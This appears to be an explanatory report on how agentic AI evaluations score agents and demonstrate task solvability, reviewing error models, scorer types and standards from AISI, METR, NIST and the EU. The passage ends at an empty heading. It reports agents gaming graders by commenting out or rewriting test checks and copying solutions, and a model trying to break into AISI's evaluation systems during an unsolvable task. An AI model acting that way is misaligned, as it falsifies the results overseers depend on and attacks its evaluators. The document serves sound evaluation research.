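# Standards for automated scoring and evidence of solvability in agentic AI evaluations

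## What is an agentic evaluation, and what can go wrong between an agent's work and its score?

An agentic evaluation is a test in which an AI system uses tools over many steps in an environment and is scored on the result. The system being tested, called an agent, is a language model together with the software, usually called a harness, that lets it run commands, read the output and continue. Companies use these tests to compare models, and governments use them to find out whether a model can do something dangerous. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs agents against simulated company networks to see whether they can break in. Official bodies and academic groups have written rules for how these tests should score an agent's work and how their builders should show that the tasks can be solved.

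### One task, taken apart

In a small hypothetical task, an agent has to repair a program that adds up expense claims from a file but crashes whenever a row has no amount.

The *prompt* is the text the agent starts from: "The program crashes on rows with a blank amount. Change it so that blank amounts count as zero." The *environment* is a sandbox, a sealed-off computer that holds the program and a few example files. The *tools* are a command line and a text editor. The agent opens the program, runs it on an example to see the crash, edits a line or two, runs it again and stops. As the agent works, the evaluation software records a *transcript*, the full log of the agent's messages, tool calls and results. The *scorer*, here a script, then runs the repaired program on five files the agent never saw and compares the printed totals with the right ones. If all five match, the agent passes. One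 task instance like this is a *sample*. An evaluation may hold dozens or hundreds of samples, and the headline number is usually the share that passed.

The scorer in this example checks the final state the agent left behind and ignores what the agent wrote about its work. In the flight-booking example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the agent may say it has booked the flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes scorers automatically, makes this a rule. When the final state and the transcript both bear on a requirement, the state takes precedence, because text is the easiest evidence for an agent to fake.

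*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also counts among a task's components a reference solution, meaning a stored answer known to be correct, and a budget of processors, memory and time. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out at a command line, more than half of the failed attempts ran out of time. A longer time limit closed a gap of 20 percentage points between harnesses running the same model, GPT-5.4. A task must therefore count as solvable only if it can be solved with the resources the agent gets.

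A multiple-choice question is simpler to grade. The answer key holds "C", and grading means comparing two letters. With four options, the chance of passing by luck is one in four, which is known in advance. Keys do contain mistakes, but fixing one means changing a single letter. The expense program has no such key. Many different edits would repair it, and some edits that leave it broken would look like repairs. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) attributes the difficulty of grading agents to the elaborate setup they need and to their unstructured output, which may be code, edited files or free text.

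### Two links, and the ways they break

A pass on the expense task is meant to show that the agent can repair programs. This inference depends on two conditions. The first, *task validity*, holds when an agent can accomplish the task if and only if it has the capability under test. The second, *outcome validity*, holds when the scorer returns a pass if and only if the agent accomplished the task. Both terms come from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in the same paper. Because each condition is an "if and only if", each can fail in two ways.

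The first link, from task to verdict, can fail in two ways. If the blank row happens to come last in all five hidden files, an agent could make the program stop reading at the first blank, and every total would still match. The scorer would then pass a program that is still broken, which is a *false accept*. If another agent repairs the program properly, but the repaired version prints 120.5 where the script expects 120.50, the scorer would fail a working program, which is a *false reject*. Anthropic describes a similar case on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing the results of scientific papers, where the scorer marked down "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…".

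The plainest fault in the link from capability to task is the *impossible task*. If the sandbox makes the program file read-only, even an excellent programmer can't edit it. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. One task concerned the computer's battery percentage, but the benchmark's virtual machine had no battery data.

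The opposite fault is a *shortcut*, a way to earn a pass without doing what the task was meant to test. Suppose the sandbox still contains the project's version history, including the corrected program, and the agent copies it. The program now works and the scorer is right to pass it, but the pass is not evidence of skill at repair. A shortcut can also make the verdict wrong. An agent that rewrites the scorer's test files so that they always succeed has left the program broken and earned a false accept. Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, call the first kind "solution contamination" and the second "grader gaming". In their own logs they found agents looking up newer versions of the code they had to fix, and agents commenting out the checks that would have failed them. What matters for the validity of a measurement is that the solution violated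 the evaluator's intent, according to the background to that work from NIST, the US standards agency. Whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule is a separate question.

A shortcut can be as simple as returning nothing. τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, includes requests that an airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that returns nothing also leaves the database unchanged, and Zhu and colleagues found that it passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. The scorer works as its builders specified. Zhu and colleagues attribute the problem to the task, because an agent can succeed without being able to look up or interpret the rules.

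Some defects fit more than one link. One Terminal-Bench task asked agents to speed up a database query, but its scorer also required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the prompt didn't mention. That could be called an over-strict scorer or an incomplete task. Buchanan and colleagues label it a mismatch between instruction and verification, and the fix they report was to the prompt. For such cases, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) provides a practical test in its audit rubric, which considers whether a competent developer, reading only the prompt, could reliably produce a passing solution. If so, the agent is responsible for a fail, but if the developer would have had to guess, the task is at fault, even when the agent's work was also flawed.

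### What the faults do to a pass rate

A simple model shows how these faults add up. Let *s* be the share of samples that are solvable and *c* the agent's true success rate on those. Let *r* be the false-reject rate, the share of accomplished work that the scorer fails, and *a* the false-accept rate, the share of unaccomplished work that it passes. The agent accomplishes *s·c* of all samples and the scorer passes 1−*r* of these. Of the remaining 1−*s·c*, it wrongly passes a fraction *a*. Hence:

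reported pass rate = *s·c*·(1−*r*) + (1−*s·c*)·*a*

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this relation for language models that grade other models' answers, with *s·c* written as a single true accuracy. The paper's correction, based on this relation, is the one Rogan and Gladen proposed in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests.

If *s* = 0.9, *c* = 0.6, *r* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.05, then out of 1,000 samples, 900 are solvable and the agent accomplishes 540. The scorer passes 486 of those 540, along with 23 of the 460 that the agent did not accomplish. The reported success rate is therefore 509 in 1,000, or about 0.51, even though the agent accomplishes 60% of the solvable samples.

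| Faults present | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.600 |
| Impossible tasks only (*s* = 0.9) | 0.540 |
| False rejects only (*r* = 0.1) | 0.540 |
| False accepts only (*a* = 0.05) | 0.620 |
| All of them | 0.509 |
| All except false accepts | 0.486 |

In the last two rows, a team that fixes every false accept but no other errors moves the score further from the truth, from 0.509 to 0.486, because the errors had been partly cancelling out. A plausible score is therefore weak evidence that the scorer works.

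The same faults also raise the scores of agents whose true rate is below about 21% and lower the scores of those above it. An agent with a true rate of 5% would score almost 9% on this evaluation, and more than half of its passes would be false. One with a true rate of 95% would score about 78%. Even a flawless agent would score only 81.5%, and someone watching successive models approach that figure might well mistake it for a limit of the technology.

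Dong and colleagues re-examined 150 recorded fails from five benchmarks of web and desktop work. Scorers had rejected good work in 10.7% of them, and broken tasks accounted for another 4.7%. False rejects make up a similar share of fails in the worked example (54 of 491, or 11%), so *r* = 0.1 is realistic, at least for a benchmark where about half the samples pass. Impossible tasks produce 19% of the example's fails, about four times the audit's overall figure, though the audit found a similar share (5 of 23) on AssistantBench, whose tasks depend on the live web. These samples are small, and because the audit covered only fails, it gives no estimate of *a*.

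In a much worse case, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. Its score rose to 95% after a researcher at Anthropic found rigid number-matching, some ambiguous instructions, and tasks whose random results nobody could reproduce exactly. Part of that gain came from a less restrictive harness. If the faults had accounted for all of it and there were no false accepts, the product *s*·(1−*r*) would have been about 0.44.

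An evaluator who knows the error rates can invert the formula by subtracting *a* from the reported rate, dividing by 1−*r*−*a*, and then dividing by *s*. Lee and colleagues estimate the two error rates by having people label a set of answers that the grader has also marked. This labelling can't reveal *s*, because on an impossible sample the agent's work really is unfinished and the scorer correctly fails it. The fault goes unnoticed until someone tries to solve the task, which is why separate evidence of solvability is needed.

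The model assumes that *r* and *a* are the same for every agent. If they were, faults would narrow the gaps between agents' scores without changing their order, and this is largely what Buchanan and colleagues found. They identified defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. Repairing them raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points in some cases, but the new ranking of 19 agents was highly correlated with the old one (0.958), and no agent moved more than three places. But error rates can also depend on the agent. Stronger models find valid solutions that the test's designers did not anticipate, which raises *r* for those models. The evaluation group METR found tasks in its own benchmark that told agents to reach a certain score while the scorer required them to exceed it. According to Anthropic, models that followed the instruction scored worse than models that ignored it.

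The formula does not account for solution contamination. An agent that copies the answer has accomplished the task, so its success counts toward *c* and inflates it. Impossible tasks can also affect how an agent behaves. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking task that was accidentally unsolvable. The model under test was so persistent that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. If nobody can solve a task honestly, the only ways to pass it are dishonest, so *s* and *a* are probably not independent.

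### Why an underestimate can be the worse error

The ranking of agents may be enough for a leaderboard, but decisions about dangerous capabilities tend to depend on the success rate itself. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards once a model succeeds at 55% of some set of hacking tasks. The agent in the worked example actually succeeds at 60%, which should trigger the safeguards, but its reported score of 51% would not.

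Such scores often enter a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), these arguments often assume that if a model does not show a capability in evaluations, it probably cannot cause harm with it. False rejects and impossible tasks undermine that assumption. On December 1, 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models, with their cyber safeguards off, had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If a configuration error had made that network impossible to break into, all three models would have scored zero, and those scores would have looked like evidence of safety.

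Overestimates do harm too. They can trigger unnecessary restrictions, and they reward models that exploit loopholes over models that keep to the task. But people are more likely to check a surprising pass on a dangerous task than a fail they expected, and AISI reads transcripts by hand before publishing capability results to make sure that shortcuts have not inflated them. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which concerns ways of drawing out the most a model can do, calls avoiding the underestimation of risk-relevant capabilities "a key priority". In *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, AISI's rules for people who build evaluations, Black, Arbeid and colleagues warn that an overly strict answer format can hide a capability, and that builders who never ask how an expert would do the job risk "severely underestimating" the agent.

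## Which documents set requirements for agentic evaluations, and whom do they bind?

Most of the rules for agentic evaluations are optional, including the part of AISI's standard that gives advice about answer formats and experts. None of the documents is a law. Three are admission rules, written by organisations deciding which evaluations to buy or host. Two are guidance from government bodies, which nobody has to follow. One is a European code that AI companies can sign as a way of complying with a law, and the rest are academic checklists.

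### The UK institute's standard

Black and colleagues wrote the *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* for people who wanted to contribute to AISI's private suite of tests of what AI systems can do on their own. A contributor copies AISI's template, builds the evaluation in Inspect (AISI's open-source evaluation software) and runs automated checks on the code. An AISI reviewer then reads the evaluation and, if they approve it, AISI adds it to the suite and takes over maintaining it. This is probably why so many of the requirements concern file names, code formatting and notes for future maintainers.

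The standard is undated, but it existed by late 2024. UK AISI referred applicants to it in the terms of a bounty for new evaluations, which launched on 5 November that year. UK AISI offered applicants who reached the second stage £2,000 towards computing costs, and expected to pay £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task.

It is unclear whether AISI still applies the standard. The bounty's last deadline was 15 March 2025. The text still uses the name AI Safety Institute, which AISI dropped on 14 February 2025, so AISI has probably not revised it since. Black and colleagues also wanted evaluations hard enough to stay useful for 12 to 24 months, which for the bounty's submissions means until March 2027 at the latest. Even if the standard still applies, the first evaluations accepted under it are near the end of the period they were meant to stay useful.

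The standard has a required part and a recommended part, which divide the main subjects as follows.

| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Full automation, with no manual grading | A pass/fail main score, with auxiliary scores beside it; model graders only for matching an answer to a known correct one |
| Evidence that the tasks work | A log of a model or a person completing one sample, or one per category; a trial run on a frontier model, with a manual check of the logs | Tasks that are hard for current models but possible in theory; advice from an expert in the field |
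| Tests of the code | Tests of any custom scorers and tools, and of the loading of outside data | A test that completes one sample from start to finish |
| Outside resources | Tests that they load | Static copies of websites and services that may change |

Some of these divisions are odd. Grading must be automatic, but the limits on model graders are only advice, so a builder could have a language model rate every answer from 1 to 10, use that rating as the main score, and still meet the scoring requirement. An evaluation with 200 samples in a single category could qualify with one completed sample, even if nobody had ever solved the other 199. An AISI reviewer might well object to either evaluation, but could not point to a written requirement that rules it out. Black and colleagues "ask that you restrict" model grading, which sounds like a condition, but the request appears under the heading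 for optional guidelines.

### Two other sets of admission rules

METR, which advised AISI on its bounty, had been running its own. It paid outsiders to build tasks that test for dangerous abilities, such as whether an agent can copy itself onto a new server. According to METR's *Introduction* to its Task Development Guide, it paid $300 for each hour a professional would need to complete the task, and paid out more than $100,000. AISI's payments depended largely on how long a task took to build, whereas METR's formula paid the most for tasks that take longest to complete, which are also the hardest to try out before use.

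To be paid, a task's author usually had to supply a record of a quality-assurance run, in which another person attempts the task with the resources the agent would have. METR's *Quality Assurance* chapter makes exceptions for tasks with an earlier track record, such as a homework assignment the author once completed, and for tasks too long to try in full. Full payment also required a written account of the task and of how its author had tested it. According to METR's *Documentation*, quality assurance was the main difficulty in judging submissions.

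Under METR's *Specification*, an author proposing a task states whether scoring will be manual or automatic and, if manual, how long it will take. METR was therefore willing to consider manually scored tasks that AISI's standard would have excluded.

METR closed the bounty to new submissions on 18 November 2024, thirteen days after AISI announced its own. According to METR's *Pausing the Bounty*, the closure is indefinite, though METR still invited ideas and offered contract work to people who could build tasks. The guide remains public, but METR no longer uses it to award bounties for new tasks from outsiders.

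The third set of rules governed Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluations that UK AISI launched on 13 November 2024. Anyone could propose an addition, and the paperwork was heavier than for AISI's private suite. Under Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist*, a contributor had to upload three kinds of report:

- a summary of the evaluation's overall quality;
- a validity report on whether the evaluation's name describes it accurately, whether its dataset is sound and whether its scoring is sound;
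- an analysis of the transcripts for each model tested, which could be limited to a random 100 samples.

The maintainers expected most contributors to use AI agents to produce these reports and advised against doing the work alone. A human maintainer read the code before accepting it. The transcript analysis is the largest addition to AISI's private standard, under which contributors check one frontier model's logs for technical failures.

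In 2026 Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Authors now host their evaluations elsewhere and apply to list them in a register. The checklist has moved to a template from the organisation Generality Labs, and Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* describes it as "no longer enforced here", though still useful for self-review. An entry in the register therefore doesn't show that anyone carried out the old validity review. Anyone who changes an evaluation already in the collection must still add tests for any substantial new logic, run the evaluation on a few samples, and, importantly for anyone comparing scores over time, raise its version number if the change could affect results.

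### Guidance from governments

The US document, NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is a draft that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released for comment on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers agents as well as language models. It is written mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI systems, and adoption is voluntary. Its practices are grouped into three stages, which are setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

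The Center called these practices "preliminary" and asked commenters which were established and which were only emerging, so an evaluator who departs from the draft is not necessarily departing from a consensus. The draft concentrates on what models are capable of. Princeton University researchers urged NIST to widen the scope by making reliability a separate objective, because accuracy alone is not enough.

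Comments on the draft of AI 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. In November it released a draft on uplift studies, which measure how far AI improves a person's ability to do something. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced this draft as SP 2400-801. It is at most a companion to AI 800-2, not a revision of it.

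The other government document is *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It covers the automated evaluation of large language models and is meant for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not make. It addresses how to use existing evaluations, but not how to build new ones. The Network completed it in July 2026 as its first guidance document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

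Agentic evaluations are also out of scope, although the Network adds that its practices "apply to many agentic evaluations as well". For example, someone testing an agent also needs to define what the test is meant to measure and keep the scoring the same when comparing models. But agents raise further problems, and the Network's list of these includes their reliability, the design of the software around them and the configuration of the sandbox. On these problems, the Network's ten members only refer readers to four documents, one of which is an unfinished draft: NIST AI 800-2, a METR protocol, a paper on agent reliability and the checklist by Zhu and colleagues.

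### The European code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the only one of these documents tied to a law. The European Commission released it on 10 July 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. The rules on testing are in Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter.

The AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models on the European market. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Companies that sign the Code commit to Appendix 3 as part of meeting those duties. The duties also apply to companies that don't sign, but they may show compliance in some other way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*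 (2025). The same overview says the rules took effect on 2 August 2025 and the Commission could begin to enforce them on 2 August 2026, for instance by demanding information or recalling a model.

The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk rules. Benchmark builders are not among them, so a university group breaks no commitment by publishing a faulty benchmark, although a signatory may break one by relying on that benchmark in a risk assessment.

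Appendix 3 is more general than AISI's standard. Signatories must ensure that their evaluations have internal validity (the result is correct for the conditions of the test), external validity (it also holds outside them) and reproducibility. They must also draw out the model's abilities with up-to-date methods and use qualified staff and, with some exceptions, independent evaluators. The Commission leaves the choice of scorer to the company. The provision most relevant to scoring faults requires the testing team to have enough engineering support to find and fix software bugs that might make a model look less capable than it is.

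The voluntary standards can still help a company show reproducibility. European Commission guidance in the chapter's glossary lists using publicly available technical standards for model evaluation as one way to do this. A signatory could cite a published standard as part of its evidence, although following one would not by itself establish that the results were valid.

Signatories also agree to run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, which don't have to meet Appendix 3. The Code gives automated evaluations as the example. But Appendix 3 applies to the evaluations required in a full risk assessment, which a company must carry out at least once before release, and it makes no exception there for automated ones. A company can therefore run an automated hacking test as a quick check halfway through training without meeting the appendix, but must meet it when using the same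 test in the full assessment.

### The academic checklists

In 2024, Anka Reuel and colleagues at Stanford published BetterBench, a general checklist of 46 practices for AI benchmarks that covers a benchmark from design to retirement. Zhu and colleagues built on earlier work of this kind, but thought it had mostly concerned multiple-choice questions and text generation.

Zhu and colleagues began work on their Agentic Benchmark Checklist by studying 17 agentic benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won an award at a peer-reviewed conference. They combined lessons from these with published reports of faults, software testing methods and their own experience of building benchmarks. They also surveyed existing evaluation frameworks, including Inspect and METR's protocols. Four of the authors worked at AISI, so the academic and official documents are less independent of each other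 than their origins suggest.

The checklist has ten items on task validity, twenty on outcome validity and thirteen on reporting. The outcome validity items that apply to a benchmark depend on what the agent produces and how the scorer checks it. For example, a benchmark that runs tests on an agent's code can skip the items on matching text. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, giving one point for each item a benchmark satisfied and averaging the points over the items that applied to it.

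This method weights every item within a part equally. A benchmark loses one point if it leaves the answers where an agent can reach them, and one point if it doesn't state which version of a tool the agent should use, though the first fault can make every score meaningless. Zhu and colleagues had to run experiments on the benchmark itself to find out how much a fault mattered.

No organisation uses these points to accept or reject benchmarks. A builder who can't satisfy an item can still publish the benchmark, but is supposed to document the attempts to fix the problem, estimate its effect on the scores and explain how to read the results. AISI's standard doesn't allow this for its required items, so a contributor can't submit tasks that need a human grader, even with an explanation.

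## Why should scoring be fully automated, and when do scoring programs err?

Black and colleagues ban manual grading without giving a reason. They want an evaluation to behave the same way every time AISI runs it, and the same model to keep getting the same score. A program that compares two files gives the same verdict every time, but human graders are less consistent. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of three open-source projects (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) reviewed 47 changes that their projects had already accepted, without being told where the changes came from. The maintainers accepted only 68%. They didn't have the automatic checks they normally use, so everyday review is probably more consistent.

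Automation also makes it practical to score large numbers of runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) draws on 64 runs of the model o3 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. If each run covered the whole set, there were 32,000 solutions to grade. Grading them by hand at ten minutes each would take more than 5,000 hours, and the work would have to be repeated for each new model.

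However, a faulty scoring program repeats its mistake on every run and for every model, usually with nobody reading the answers. AISI's testing rules are meant to catch such faults early. They require custom scorers to have unit tests, which are short programs that give the scorer a known input and check its result. They also recommend an end-to-end test, ideally with a mocked model, a stand-in that returns prewritten replies. With a mocked model, the test costs almost nothing to run, and if it fails, the fault is in the evaluation's code, not in the model.

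The standard leaves the choice of test inputs to the contributor. For tasks that don't need a full trial by a person, METR suggests submitting an invalid solution, a partly correct one and the best one available, and checking that each gets the expected score. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends using a gold solver, a stand-in agent that submits the reference solution, and testing unusual inputs wherever a scorer searches for a pattern in text. The invalid and partly correct submissions are still needed because a gold solver can only reveal that a scorer rejects good work, not that it accepts bad work.

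Sometimes a scoring program reaches no verdict, for instance because it crashes. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* for the Inspect software, a crash is logged as an error, while a scorer that can't decide may mark the sample as unscored, which removes it from the average. If an agent passes 50 of 100 samples and the scorer can't judge 10 of the others, the pass rate is 50% if those ten count as fails and 56% if they are left out. Leaving them out makes sense when the scorer is at fault, but it would raise the pass rate of an agent whose garbled answers caused the problem. Under METR's *Desiderata*, a list of what METR wanted in a task, an invalid answer such as "I don't know" where a number belongs should score zero without causing an error.

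### What automatic scoring leaves out

METR preferred automatic scoring but, unlike AISI, did not require it. *Desiderata* advises against asking an agent to create a playable video game, because someone would have to grade it by hand. It suggests asking for a payment system that can pass automated tests instead. Switching tasks makes grading easier but also changes what the evaluation measures.

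The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns about this kind of substitution. It argues that automating scoring pushes evaluators towards abilities that are easy to score by machine, and towards proxies for the ability they actually care about. It therefore asks evaluators to treat automation as an explicit design choice and to check automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. AISI's standard permits that comparison but doesn't require it. People could grade a sample once to validate the scoring program, which could then grade everything after that.

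METR's *Research Update* (2025) points out that developers often train models on rewards that a program computes. Models may therefore be better at tasks that a program can score than at other tasks. If so, a benchmark made up only of scoreable tasks would overstate how useful the models are.

METR tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its solutions and found none that the projects could have used without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but one of those had a fault in its core function, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The researchers estimated that each of the four needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, compared with the roughly 1.3 hours people had taken to do the original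 tasks.

METR's 2026 study was larger and used better judges. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems, and 265 of these solutions had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers had accepted only 68% of human-written solutions, so METR divided their acceptance rate for AI solutions by 68% to allow for their inconsistency. The adjusted rate was still 24 percentage points below the automatic pass rate, and about half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been accepted. The result hardly changed when METR counted any solution that was at least 80% of the way to acceptance. The agents had only one attempt each, without the feedback a human contributor would normally get, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

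Only part of this gap is scoring error. The maintainers rejected some solutions because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so those are false accepts. They rejected others because the code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions. The task in SWE-bench Verified is to write a working fix, so passing these solutions was correct. The score is misleading when someone reads it as the share of real programming work an agent can finish.

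### How each kind of scorer errs

Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Validity Review*, a guide for checking whether an evaluation measures what it claims to, ranks scorers by how closely they are tied to the outcome:

- *Direct measurement* is the best. The scorer checks the outcome itself, for example by running the agent's code on test data or by confirming that the agent has obtained a password from a server.
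- A *strong proxy* is something very closely tied to the outcome, such as the presence of the right answer in a reply to an unambiguous question. The guide generally accepts this for question-and-answer tests.
- A *weak proxy* is only loosely tied to the outcome. Checking that code compiles, without running it, is one example.

A scorer's technique doesn't determine its rank, because a check of the final state can be a direct measurement or a weak proxy, depending on which state it checks. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist by Zhu and colleagues is instead organised by technique, and its items address the errors typical of each. Two further items, labelled O.c, cover model graders.

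| Scorer | Items | What the items ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-string and substring match | O.a.1–2 | Accept equivalent wording and redundant words |
| Substring match | O.b.1–3 | Handle words such as "not"; resist lists of every possible answer; use answers that are hard to guess |
| Unit and end-to-end tests | O.d.1–2 | Verify the tests, for example by hand; measure their quality objectively |
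| Fuzz tests | O.e.1–3 | Cover edge cases and all relevant kinds of input; use inputs that affect the output |
| End-to-end tests | O.f.1–2 | Exercise every relevant part of the code; give the same result each time |
| State check | O.g.1–3 | Accept every valid end state; also check what should not have changed; avoid end states that trivial changes can produce |
| Match of a final answer after several steps of reasoning | O.h.1–2 | State the required format; make guessing unlikely to work |
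| Quality measure | O.i.1 | Use a measure that agents can't exploit |

#### Matching text

A *whole-string match* passes an answer only if it is identical to the stored one. It typically errs by rejecting a correct answer that differs by a space or a capital letter, which is a false reject. Programmers reduce this problem by normalising both texts, or removing differences that don't matter, before comparing them. The exact-match scorer in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* does this and can also hold several acceptable answers. METR wanted scorers to go further and read a number correctly even if the agent submitted it as text.

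Zhu and colleagues and METR differ on how far a scorer should forgive a wrong format. According to Zhu and colleagues, an agent that ignores a format stated in the prompt has failed. They object only to unstated requirements, and cite a finding that such hidden assumptions had lowered measured performance by 5.3%. METR wanted scorers to tolerate minor formatting errors in general. METR's position seems better for tests of dangerous abilities, because a model that has found a password can use it even if it reports the password in the wrong kind of quotation marks.

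A *substring match* passes any reply that contains the stored answer. It won't reject a correct answer because of the words around it, but it is more likely to accept a wrong one. If the answer is "Paris", the scorer will pass "It is not Paris" and a reply that lists every capital in Europe. One remedy is to choose an answer that an agent is very unlikely to produce by accident. METR gives the example of a computer forensics task with a yes-or-no answer, which an agent could guess half the time, and suggests having the agent find a random ten-character string instead. If the string contains only lower-case letters and digits, there are more than three quadrillion possibilities.

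With such a string, a substring match is sound because a match proves that the agent did the work. Inspect Evals accepts substring matching in this case. It otherwise considers the method a weak proxy for judging natural language, such as whether a reply is a refusal, and prefers a model grader there.

#### Running the agent's code

*Unit tests* run individual parts of a program on hand-picked inputs and check whether the results are correct. They accept incorrect work when they miss a case, and reject correct work when they check for something the task didn't require. SWE-bench Verified, discussed below, has both problems.

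*Fuzz tests* use automatically generated inputs. The scorer runs the agent's program and a reference program on each one, and passes the agent if the outputs agree. The number of inputs matters less than their variety. For example, an agent may be asked to write a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If every test input is negative, a program that always returns zero will pass, however many inputs there are.

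This error was large in KernelBench, where the task is to write kernels, small programs that carry out calculations on a graphics chip. The benchmark's fuzz tests filled arrays with random numbers but never changed the arrays' shape or layout in memory, so a kernel that worked for only one shape and layout could pass. Zhu and colleagues re-examined a collection of kernels published by another team and found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points. The overstatement could be larger or smaller for another set of kernels.

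*End-to-end tests* simulate a user's whole path through software, such as logging in, filing an expense claim and checking the total. They come closer to real use than unit tests, but they depend on more components, and some fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's work. SWE-Lancer's tests, for example, have fixed time limits that a slow computer might exceed. Small failure rates add up, so if a sample has ten checks and each fails at random once in a hundred runs, a perfect solution will fail almost 10% of the time.

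#### Checking the final state

A *state check* compares what the agent left behind, such as a file or a database record, with what should be there. It can reject good work if the task has several valid outcomes and the builder thought of only one. If the check covers only the part of the system that the task concerns, it can also accept harmful work. For example, an agent that changes the right setting but also deletes somebody's files would pass. Under the checklist, builders should therefore also check states that are irrelevant to the task.

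A state check can also accept evidence that doesn't prove success. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. One kind of attack succeeds only if the application's database runs a certain command. The scorer searched the database's log for the command's name, which can appear there even if the command never ran. Zhu and colleagues found that this had inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points.

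Another attack required the agent to make the application contact a particular server. The scorer checked only whether anything had contacted that server, so agents could pass by contacting it themselves. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious because agents kept passing in trial runs. Success rates fell by 10 points after Zhu and colleagues blocked direct access. Inspect Evals gives almost the same fault, checking that something accessed a port without verifying that the attack worked, as an example of a weak proxy.

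Zhu and colleagues classify the log fault under O.g.1, which requires every valid end state to count as a success. But O.g.1 protects against false rejects, and the fault in CVE-Bench produced false accepts. O.g.3, on trivial changes, fits the fault better. Still, none of the three items requires that only success could have produced the state being checked, so a builder could reasonably tick all three and still make CVE-Bench's mistake.

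Some tasks have no correct end state. In MLE-bench, agents build machine-learning models for past competitions, where a better model is always possible. The benchmark therefore uses a *quality measure*, in this case the place that the agent's entry would have taken on the competition's leaderboard. An agent may find a way to raise such a measure without doing better work, but Zhu and colleagues judged leaderboard places hard to exploit in this way.

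### SWE-bench Verified errs in both directions

SWE-bench Verified has had more scrutiny than most benchmarks. Each problem comes from a real report of a bug or a missing feature in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent sees the report and the code as it stood at the time, but not the tests. The scorer applies the agent's change and runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other already passes and should still pass after the change, to check that nothing else has broken.

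SWE-bench Verified was made to fix flaws in the original SWE-bench, from 2023. Some of the original's problem descriptions were vague, and some of its tests rejected correct fixes or could fail on the wrong operating system or version of Python. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 of them.

#### Bad fixes that pass

According to Zhu and colleagues, who draw on an earlier study, agents had passed about 5% of the 500 problems without fixing them, which raised scores by about 2%. In one of their examples, a function in seaborn, a tool for drawing charts, couldn't fit a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values when some were missing. In the only relevant test, *x* and *y* were missing from the same rows, so an agent's fix passed even though it removed missing values from each column separately. If row 3 has no *x* and row 8 has no *y*, the two columns still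 end up the same length, so the program carries on, pairs values from different rows and fits a curve to points that were never in the data.

Item O.d.2 of the checklist suggests coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests, as an objective measure of a test's quality. Coverage would not have exposed this fault, because the faulty fix runs the same lines whether or not it pairs the values correctly. To catch it, someone has to think of testing data with gaps in different rows.

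#### Good fixes that fail

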